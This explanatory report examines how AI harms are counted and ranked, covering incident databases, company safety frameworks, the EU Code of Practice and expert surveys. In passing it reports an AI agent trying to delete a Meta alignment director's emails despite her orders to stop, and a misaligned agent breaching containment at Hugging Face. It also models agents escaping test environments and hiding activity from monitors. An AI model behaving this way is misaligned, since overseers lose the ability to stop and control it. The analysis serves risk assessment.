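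The OECD followed the definitions in 2025 with a paper on a common framework for reporting incidents. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, cites that paper in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* still classified events by the same basic test, whether harm had occurred or was only plausible. The monitor is a database that software compiles from news articles, with an AI-written explanation for each label.

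Of 17 consecutive OECD entries dated 1 and 2 December 2026, eight are classed as incidents and nine as hazards. Only one of the nine hazards is an attack that nearly did harm, in which hackers used AI against two Greek ministries and security teams stopped them. Another concerns Chinese companies getting round US export controls on chips. The other seven are warnings or advice, including one from Denmark's central bank about AI and financial stability and one from Elon Musk about human extinction. The OECD had already classed a government-commissioned paper as a hazard in its entry *UK Government Warns of Major AI Risks in Expert Report* (2023).

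Anyone using the monitor to learn about possible future events would first need to separate near misses from warnings. A foiled attack is evidence about how often attackers try and how well defences hold, but a speech about extinction is evidence only that someone is worried. If ten newspapers interview Musk on ten different days, the monitor's count of hazards may rise without any change in the danger.

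The incident label also covers allegations, such as a lawsuit by American parents who argue that Google's AI harms their children's education. One of the nine hazards, however, involved actual harm. The British AI minister had advised people to keep two bank accounts after an AI-assisted attack on the Department for Work and Pensions disrupted welfare and pension services. The software labelled this a hazard because the article was mainly about the advice.

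### What the incident databases hold

In early December 2026 the OECD monitor held about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The older AI Incident Database, which Booth (2026) described in TIME as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, relies on human editors, and its numbering had reached only 1,618 by the end of July. The twelvefold difference comes from how each database finds and selects cases, and does not measure how much harm there is.

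Most published trends come from the smaller database. According to Shadow AI Watch, a site on AI governance, Stanford University's AI Index lists 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Booth reported growth of about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. These totals include both harms that occurred and cases in which AI "nearly caused harm", according to Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the series.

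*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), by an editor of the AI Incident Database, describes the 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27 of them, political influence for 25, errors in court filings and other formal records for 19, and robots, self-driving cars and similar machines for 18. Synthetic sexual imagery accounts for 12, and AI agents or cybersecurity for 11. In one of those 11, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite her commands to stop.

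MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm, since there are too many for people to review carefully (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). The classifications make the entries easier to compare but not more representative, because the tracker starts from the same news reports.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of entries in a database depends on at least four things:

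*N* = *E* × *h* × *p* × *d*

Here *E* is exposure (how much people use AI), *h* is the number of harmful events per unit of use, *p* is the share of those events that reach the database, and *d* is the average number of entries for each event that does. The trend in *h* shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, and *E* × *h* gives the total harm, but the databases publish *N* rather than either of these.

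Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, ChatGPT grew from 200 million to 700 million weekly users within about a year. If exposure grew as fast as that, the number of recorded incidents per user fell by 56%. But better reporting could also explain the entire rise. If journalists and volunteers had caught 2% of incidents in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025, the count would have grown by 55% with no change in harm. In the OECD's monitor, incidents have recently attracted more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so the trend depends on the choice of denominator. That share of news isn't a rate of harm either, since a month of big product launches would lower it.

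Kosovo shows how reporting shapes the count. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and searched earlier coverage in the local press. As a result, Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries on political influence, although it has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as measures of frequency. Other countries may have had as many fake videos that no editor looked for.

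Entries also vary widely in the scale of harm they cover. One covers scammers who used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee, and another covers a platform used by scam networks with proceeds of $75 million, but each adds one to the total. The 27 new entries on scams are also far fewer than the AI-related complaints in the FBI's figures, which at the 2025 pace would number about 5,600 over three months in the United States alone.

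Duplicates, by contrast, inflate the count. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event, but it can't always match new coverage to an old event. One of its entries for 2 December concerns Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. The settlement was not new, and the copying was older still, but the entry seems to have appeared because a Croatian novelist's work was among the books.

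Delays in adding incidents also distort the trend. The entries that the AI Incident Database added this summer include a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a failure of earthquake warnings from 2023. Multiplying the summer's 148 entries by four gives 592 a year, which looks like a 64% jump over 2025 but partly reflects a backlog. According to a note to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so a fair comparison would use each year's total after the same delay. Users can check for some of these effects because the AI Incident Database publishes charts of the gap between incidents and their first reports, and of which news outlets supply the most reports.

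The databases are still good at showing that a new kind of harm exists, since one well-described case may be enough. To measure how common that harm is, officials need a steady reporting channel or a known population. The ten-country survey could provide a rate for fake sexual images if researchers repeated it every year and asked about the previous twelve months. Regulators could also require reports, as the EU's Code of Practice does for serious incidents with general-purpose models. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that Britain's science department had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents, and that the reports some regulators collected were unlikely to capture new harms from the most advanced systems.

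### What British companies disclose

Company reports avoid one weakness of the incident databases, because the number of documents is known. In April 2026 a research team sponsored by the UK's AI Security Institute released the first version of the AI Risk Observatory, a dataset of AI mentions in companies' annual reports. According to a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker, *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?*, the dataset covers 9,821 reports published since 2020 by 1,362 public companies registered in the UK, with a focus on sectors that run critical infrastructure. It classifies each mention by whether it concerns the company's use of AI, a risk, an actual harm or a supplier, with finer categories such as cybersecurity or regulation.

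The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 3% in 2020 to 67% so far in 2026. Strategic pressures, cyber threats and operational problems were the most common subjects. Only seven reports, about one in 1,400, disclosed a harm from AI that had already occurred.

Both figures measure what companies disclose, so they don't show that AI risks are common and AI harms very rare. Companies write annual reports for investors, who want to know about anything that could affect the share price, and a biased hiring tool may harm many applicants without reducing profits. Warning about a possible loss also has little downside for a company and may protect it from later complaints, whereas admitting harm could lead to a lawsuit. Mentions in the dataset became more generic as they became more frequent, as would be expected if some companies were copying a standard paragraph.

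The 67% also needs some caution. The dataset sorts reports by year of publication, so most of those published in early 2026 describe 2025, and companies that publish later in the year may differ from those that publish early. Some important industries, such as civil nuclear power, have few public companies to examine. Still, the figure is a real rate of disclosure, because it is a yearly share of a known set of documents, and it shows how quickly boards came to see AI as something to warn investors about. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) used the same kind of source in the United States, examining more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies.

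### Empty records and near misses

A catastrophe that has never happened has no entries in any of these sources. That absence is not reassuring, because a few years without a rare event are to be expected whether the risk is small or moderate. It would be reassuring for a frequent harm such as AI-related fraud, where a month without any complaints to the FBI would mean that something had changed.

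Suppose that catastrophes, such as an AI system killing more than a million people, occur at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The probability of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. After *T* years without a catastrophe, an observer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/*T*. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago. Four years without a catastrophe rule out rates above 0.75 a year, or one every sixteen months, and hardly anyone believed the rate was that high. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

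The record does little to settle more realistic disagreements. Suppose someone considers annual risks of 1% and 0.01% equally likely. Four years without a catastrophe had a 96% chance under the higher estimate and a 99.96% chance under the lower one, so this person should lower the probability of the higher estimate from 50% to 49%. Even that small change depends on the assumption that the AI systems of 2023 were as dangerous as the far more capable systems of 2026.

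Near misses contain more information. If dangerous failures happen *m* times a year and a fraction *q* of them end in catastrophe, the yearly rate of catastrophe is *m* × *q*. Incident reports can help estimate *m*. Suppose that AI agents break out of their test environments four times a year. The same number of escapes would lead to an average of one catastrophe every two and a half years if one escape in ten ended in catastrophe, but one every 2,500 years if one in 10,000 did. Successful containment provides only limited evidence about *q*. Twenty contained escapes in a row would still be compatible with a *q* of up to about 14%.

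Estimates of *q* have to come from other sources, such as tests of safeguards and analysis of what an agent could have done with more time or access. These estimates may go out of date quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that stopping the summer's breach does not ensure control over agents that are more capable and better at hiding their activity. If agents hid their activity better, fewer near misses would be recorded, so a falling count could mean that systems are safer or that failures are harder to see.

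In the breach at Hugging Face, a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and the opportunity to do so came together outside an experiment designed for the purpose. Before the breach, a sceptic could argue that this had never happened. An official compiling a register can now record that it has happened once, with the date and how people stopped it, and still estimate the probability of a severe loss of control separately.

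## What AI companies' safety frameworks include and leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which describes how the company will handle the most severe risks from its models. The frameworks rarely score the likelihood of a catastrophe. They rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of AI ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. If a model could help someone with a chemistry degree make a nerve agent, for example, the company needs filters and security good enough to prevent that, whether or not it knows of anyone trying.

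For a company, testing what a model can do before releasing it is more practical than estimating the probability of an unprecedented attack next year, which nobody can test.

Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose July version was still current in early December, keeps the thresholds but gives two responses to each: what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it recommends for the whole industry but cannot commit to doing alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set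 the pace. That may be true, but it means that reaching a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to all the safeguards it recommends.

### Which risks get in

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is concerned with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the new version in April 2025, gives five criteria for tracking a capability. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not achievable in the same way without advanced AI) and "instantaneous or irremediable". Applied to two familiar entries, the criteria give roughly these answers:

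| Criterion | Biological weapon made with AI's help | AI-enabled fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, it happens daily |
| Measurable by testing models | Yes | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | Not at its present size |
| Net new | Yes, for people who could not make one otherwise | Doubtful, since AI mostly makes an old crime cheaper |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Mostly no, since banks and police can respond as it grows |

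Fraud falls far short of the severity criterion. A $100 billion loss would be about 112 times the AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. Biased hiring and false news stories also existed before advanced AI, and institutions can usually address them after they start. The criteria therefore exclude most ongoing harms without mentioning them. They also barely address likelihood, because "plausible" only requires a believable path from the model to the harm.

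The clearest omission was persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked in the first version of its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. It would deal with them through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models after release.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique, the blogger Mowshowitz objected that the framework applied only to specific, named and measurable threats. Mowshowitz was partly sympathetic to the fifth criterion, agreeing that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out. But persuasion might prevent a response, because the people who would have to stop it would be among those persuaded. This seems right for an extreme case, but is much less convincing for the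 false articles and fake images that circulate today, which many people notice and oppose.

In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws. It was still using the framework in August, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied it to Astra, a model then in development, and concluded that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level. That conclusion concerns the probability that the model has an ability, whereas a risk register estimates the probability that someone will use it to cause a disaster.

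Anthropic has no comparable checklist in its policy. It limits the policy to "catastrophic risk" in the plain meaning of the words, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Four thresholds follow:

- help with making known chemical or biological weapons
- help with making new ones
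- AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, raising the odds of a later catastrophe
- AI that automates or greatly speeds up research, including research on AI itself

In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic justifies a similar choice of risks by saying that the harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. "Hard to reverse" is close in meaning to OpenAI's "irremediable". The proposal also covers offensive cyber operations, which have no threshold of their own in the company's policy. Anthropic still tests models for hacking ability and reports the results separately.

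The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies plausible routes to severe harm and the minimum ability a model would need to play its part in each. It calls these minimum abilities "critical capability levels", and they cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has broadly similar concerns about severe harm, but its framework's categories don't include manipulation.

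### What a system card shows about a weapon

AI companies usually publish a *system card* with each model they release, reporting the tests they ran and the safeguards they chose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities but not "CB-2" ones. Roughly, CB-1 means that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. CB-2 means that it could stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

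Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 5.5 partly on a comparison with the earlier Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models.

In November Anthropic judged that the stronger Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the model's system card. Participants used the model on demanding scientific tasks, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage task, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have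 finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between the two models, while the verdict stayed the same. A threshold verdict is more useful than fraud's permanent likelihood score of 5 because it can change once, but it doesn't show changes that fall short of crossing the threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and asked what higher number would have changed it. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted a reliance on trials with human participants, which are slow to repeat for every new model.

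A model below the CB-2 threshold can still be harmful. Anthropic judged an earlier model, Mythos 5, to be below CB-2 but thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also revised the threshold for new weapons in May 2026, according to its record of policy changes, so judgments from before and after that date use somewhat different criteria.

None of this gives the probability of an attack. Suppose that *n* groups a year seriously try to make a catastrophic weapon, and that a fraction *g* of them get a model's full help despite the safeguards. Each group succeeds with probability *s*₁ if it has that help and *s*₀ if it doesn't. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then

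*n* × [(1 − *g*) × *s*₀ + *g* × *s*₁]

A CB-1 finding means, in effect, that *s*₁ is well above *s*₀ for people with basic training. It leaves *n* and *g* open. With invented numbers, let *s*₀ be 0.01% and *s*₁ be 1%:

| Groups trying each year | Share that get past the safeguards | Chance of a successful attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 0.06% |
| 10 | 5% | about 0.6% |
| 10 | 50% | about 5% |

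The capability is identical in all three rows, but the highest chance is about 85 times the lowest. That difference would matter a great deal to a government deciding how much to spend on vaccines and disease surveillance, but a company deciding whether to install filters may not need to know which row it is in, because in every row filters cost little compared with a pandemic.

Some evidence about *n* and *g* exists outside the threshold findings. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. This is evidence of worrying use, but it doesn't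 show that any of the scientists was close to a weapon.

The safeguards, which determine *g*, can also differ from what a launch document suggests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in this filtering, which ended in April 2026 and which Anthropic disclosed in a later report. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biological security organization SecureBio, shows how outsiders can track safeguards after release. SecureBio regularly tests models from ten developers with 542 prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results were steady from early October to early November, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. Because a safeguard can change this much in a month, it should be measured repeatedly over time, as fraud should.

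Companies do sometimes give likelihoods, especially for loss of control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks the danger from misaligned models (models with goals their developers did not intend) into a chain of claims. It calls it "unlikely" that the models have strong covert capabilities, "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and "likely" that safeguards would limit some of the resulting harms. The Next Web reported that the overall rating rose from "very low" in February to "low". Like the British cyber agency's forecast of more attacks, these ratings give the direction of the change but not its size.

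### Where the ongoing harms go

Companies deal with most ongoing harms through rules for users, tests of how models answer, and monitoring after release. The Opus 5.5 system card reports separate results for usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single risky requests slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly when the requests were about illegal drugs. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Its results on child safety and mental health were about the same.

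These are proper measurements, and Anthropic reports worse results as well as better ones. But they measure how a model behaves in tests, not how many people it harms. None of the four thresholds in the company's policy depends on them, so a worse score on surveillance cannot trigger the same response as a finding that a model has reached the CB-2 threshold.

Misuse reports come closer to recording actual harm. Anthropic's report on December 2025 to August 2026 described misuse by spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propagandists, according to the radio station WDBO. It also covered attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, so it included both ongoing harm and a step towards a possible catastrophe. Like entries in an incident database, such cases don't show how common misuse is.

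OpenAI came much closer to publishing a rate in October 2025, when *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users whose chats showed signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced earlier that month.

| Sign in a user's chats | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
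|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures cover a specified population and period, but multiplying them by 52 would not give annual figures, because some people will appear in many weeks. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could change the results considerably.

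The table counts people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received good advice. A rate of harm would need to account for what the model told them and what happened next. In OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, 91% of the updated model's responses met the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. Still, if OpenAI repeated both measurements every quarter with the same methods, it would have most of what a register needs for this harm: its scale, its trend and whether efforts to reduce it are working.

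### What the EU asks companies to estimate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, reintroduces estimates of likelihood. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each "systemic risk". The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

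The Code gives companies a lot of freedom in how they express risk estimates. A company may use a single word such as "moderate", a matrix in which a risk is "unlikely" but has a "high" impact, or ranges of percentages and euros. Neither the Code's examples of these formats nor the UK's AI toolkit includes a time horizon. Companies must also define tiers of risk to decide whether a model is acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities, but including risk estimates is optional, so a company can still base the decision mainly on its existing thresholds.

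A systemic risk must have three features. It is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its effects can spread at scale. The Code then lists six further features that count towards treating a risk as systemic:

- it grows with a model's capabilities
- it grows with the number of users or the breadth of use
- it can develop faster than people can respond
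- it can set off or combine with other risks
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse
- a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm

The criteria do not include whether the harm has already begun. Speed and irreversibility are more easily met by the risks in the companies' own frameworks, but ongoing harms fit the criterion of growth with the number of users well. Crisis conversations with a chatbot could qualify for that reason. Fraud with a cheap voice-cloning tool probably could not, because it does not depend on the most advanced models.

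Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, which are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether other risks need assessment, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. OpenAI has signed the code, so it must assess manipulation even though it dropped persuasion from its own tracked categories.

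The Code also covers harm that has already occurred. For example, if a company learns that its model may have contributed to a death, it normally has ten days to send a first report to the EU's AI Office. This rule has no minimum number of victims, so a single suicide could trigger it, although one death is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Whether present harms need thresholds too

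Handling present harms through a separate process can give them less weight in a company's decisions. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report and then send it to the board. The board must also approve the report when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already create similar risks. The policy has no equivalent requirement for a rise in fraud or in bad answers to suicidal users. The board may well discuss these problems, particularly if families sue, but the policy sets no threshold at which it must. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a category had a similar effect, because there was no longer a threshold for manipulation that a model could cross before release.

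A defender of the frameworks can reply that thresholds are meant for risks that must be prevented. If a chatbot gives poor answers to people in crisis, the company can measure the problem, retrain the model and check whether the answers improve, as OpenAI did in 2025. After someone releases a new pathogen, improving the model does not help much. And if one framework covered every risk, a board that received fifty thresholds would probably pay less attention to the one about pandemics.

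This is a good reason to treat fraud differently from a biological weapon, but a weaker reason for having no trigger for fraud at all. A death caused by a chatbot's bad advice is "irremediable" for the person who dies, even if society can recover from it. Harms that a company could correct may also continue for years if nobody is required to correct them.

A trigger can be a rate rather than a capability. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly of this kind, since it applies if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI's own contribution. A company could write a similar rule for a harm, such as requiring the board to approve continued deployment if more than 5% of answers to suicidal users are unsafe for two months in a row.

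Such a rule would need a measure that people accept before they know the result. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not met the research threshold, which the company defines as a doubling of the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Mowshowitz disputed that decision, citing an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3 times. Depending on what the estimate measures, Anthropic could be just below its own threshold or well past it.

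## What expert surveys ask, and how the wording shapes the ranking

Expert surveys rank AI's ongoing harms against its possible disasters, which most of the government and company documents don't do. Researchers ask many experts the same questions about every risk, turn the answers into numbers and sort the risks by score. An official deciding whether false information or dangerous AI capabilities deserve more attention can then look up the ranking, but it depends heavily on what the researchers asked.

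For its *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) asked 1,111 people in 136 countries about 28 global risks, including AI. The World Economic Forum publishes a similar ranking every January, and more than 1,300 people contributed to the 2026 edition. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts about AI risks alone. In Australia, 64 experts assessed five AI threats using the method of the UK's national assessment. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published in The Strategist, summarises the results.

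| Survey | What people judged | Period | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Likelihood of harm to much of humanity, and its severity | To 2050 | 17th of 28 global risks |
| World Economic Forum | Severity | Two years and ten years | 30th over two years, 5th over ten |
| Delphi study | Probability of each of five levels of harm | 2025–2030 | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 AI risks |
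| Australian study | Likelihood of at least "moderate" harm, and its severity | Five years | 10–20% for loss of control, 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities |

### Risks that people say are already happening

The United Nations first asked how soon each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity. Respondents could choose "currently occurring", one of four later periods or "don't know". They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the impacts would be "if they were to occur by 2050". The United Nations described a global risk as "an uncertain event or condition", which could include harms that had already begun.

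The likelihood and severity questions don't suit ongoing harms well. Of the people who gave an opinion, 84% thought that misinformation and disinformation were already doing major harm, so each of them should have rated the likelihood as 7. They then had to judge how bad misinformation would be if it occurred, even though they thought it already had.

The United Nations combined the two ratings into an "importance" score. It seems to have multiplied them, since the highest score is 37.2 and two ratings of 7 would multiply to 49. The table shows the five risks that people most often called current and the five they most often placed one to seven years ahead.

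| Risk | When people expected major harm | Importance score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | Now (84%) | 35.4 | 3 |
| Rise in inequalities | Now (77%) | 34.7 | 5 |
| Geopolitical tensions | Now (76%) | 34.5 | 7 |
| Inaction on climate change | Now (70%) | 37.2 | 1 |
| Large-scale pollution | Now (64%) | 36.0 | 2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | In 1–7 years (42%) | 31.0 | 17 |
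| New pandemic | In 1–7 years (41%) | 32.1 | 12 |
| Breakdown in cybersecurity | In 1–7 years (38%) | 31.7 | 14 |
| Global financial crisis | In 1–7 years (36%) | 31.6 | 15 |
| Large-scale war | In 1–7 years (34%) | 32.6 | 10 |

All five current risks rank in the top seven. If rank had nothing to do with timing, the chance of that would be about one in 4,700. None of the five near-future risks ranks above tenth.

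One would expect this if ongoing harms automatically get a high score for likelihood, but also if the harms that people already recognise are simply the worst ones. Climate change and pollution affect billions of people, so many respondents would probably put them near the top whatever the wording. Distance in time doesn't always lower a risk's rank. A quarter of respondents thought that major harm from natural resource shortages was at least 16 years away, but these shortages rank eighth. To measure the effect of the wording, the United Nations would have had to give different versions of the questions to randomly chosen groups, but it gave everyone the same version.

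The AI entry's rank is also hard to interpret because its definition overlaps with other entries. The definition covers adverse effects of AI and related technologies, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. Inequality and misinformation also have their own entries, both near the top. Someone worried about AI-generated falsehoods could have expressed that worry under AI or misinformation, so AI's 17th place doesn't mean that respondents thought its present harms were small.

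The scores are so close that small changes in the ratings would reorder them. If AI's average likelihood and severity ratings were both about 5.6, adding a little over 0.6 to the likelihood rating would raise its score from 31.0 to 34.5, level with the risk in seventh place. If the phrase "currently occurring" shifted people's later ratings by even half a point, the effect on a risk's score would be larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring risks.

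The mix of respondents also affects the ranking. AI was among the top ten risks in two of the seven regions, one covering North Africa and Western Asia and the other covering Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. Only 14% of respondents came from those two regions, while 46% came from Europe and North America.

The United Nations also asked how able international institutions were to identify, reduce and mitigate each risk. It then picked out 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that people considered both important and poorly prepared for. AI is one of them, although it ranks 17th for importance. Inaction on climate change ranks first for importance but is not on the list, because people thought institutions were better prepared for it than for any other risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering's proposed grid of impact and preparedness could reorder the UK's risks in much the same way.

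### The same risk over two years and over ten

The World Economic Forum used to ask respondents to rate each risk's likelihood and impact, much as a risk register does. In its 2021–22 survey, it instead asked when each risk would become a critical threat to the world and which risks would be the most severe over the next ten years. In more recent surveys, respondents have rated each risk's severity over two years and over ten.

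Without a separate likelihood score, an ongoing harm can't get an automatic 5 for being certain. But people still have to decide whether to count likelihood when they rate the other risks. One person may rate an AI catastrophe by how bad it would be, while another rates it lower because they think it probably won't happen. Both answers are reasonable, but their average mixes severity with severity discounted for likelihood. This matters much less for fraud, which everyone agrees will continue.

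The Forum's results also show how much the time horizon matters. In the 2026 report, adverse outcomes of AI rank 30th in severity over two years and 5th over ten. The same people rated the same entry in the same survey, so differences in sample or definition can't explain the 25-place gap. The gap may reflect a reasonable expectation that AI will do much more harm in the 2030s than in 2027. But if the time horizon is left out, someone could correctly cite the same report as ranking AI either fifth or thirtieth.

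The Forum has a separate category for "structural forces", which are long-term shifts, such as technological acceleration and climate change, that can affect how fast risks develop and how far they spread. The Forum says that these forces are not risks in themselves. The advance of AI can therefore count as a structural force, while the damage it does counts as a risk. This distinction would have helped the United Nations, whose top-ranked risk is a failure of policy rather than a harm. However, it doesn't separate ongoing harms from possible events. Misinformation stays on the Forum's list of risks although it is already widespread.

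### Asking how much harm instead of whether there will be any

Saeri and colleagues came closest to asking a question that suits both ongoing harms and possible future events. MIT FutureTech, which led the study with the University of Queensland, has published the wording. For each risk, the researchers asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" between 2025 and 2030. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels, which the researchers defined for ten kinds of harm, such as financial loss or deaths and injuries.

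| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

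An expert who is sure that a harm is under way can leave "negligible" empty and use the other levels to show how bad they think it will get, without estimating its likelihood. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial" and 30 on "severe". Another, on disinformation, put only 0.1% on the two lowest levels because AI-assisted propaganda had already led to deaths in Russia and Ukraine. For a possible future event, the points on "negligible" can also include the chance that it never happens.

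PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the question "severely flawed" for inequality and unemployment, because there had already been substantial harm. The panellist could have expressed this view by putting all 100 points on "substantial" or worse. But the objection has some force, because the question is about harm that will "occur" in the next five years, and its wording leaves unclear whether existing harm that continues should count.

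To rank the risks, the researchers multiplied each severity level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and added the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert divides 100 points among the five levels as 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5, for an average severity of 2.55. The discrimination expert's answer averages 3.3. That is close to the whole panel's average of 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to design weapons or copy itself, even though the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% and the discrimination expert put the chance of one from discrimination at zero.

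The same thing happens at the top of the ranking. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two and gives the average severity if there is no catastrophe.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Average severity without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 3.09 |
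| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3.21 |

False information, the most familiar of the five risks, has the lowest chance of catastrophe but the highest expected harm if no catastrophe occurs. Dangerous capabilities have the highest chance of catastrophe and the lowest expected harm otherwise. When averages are almost equal, a risk with a higher chance of catastrophe must have lower expected harm without one, and the differences in the last column are small. Still, a minister responsible for preventing disasters has good reason to rank these five risks differently from one responsible for reducing everyday harm. They can do so because the experts gave a full distribution for each risk rather than a single score.

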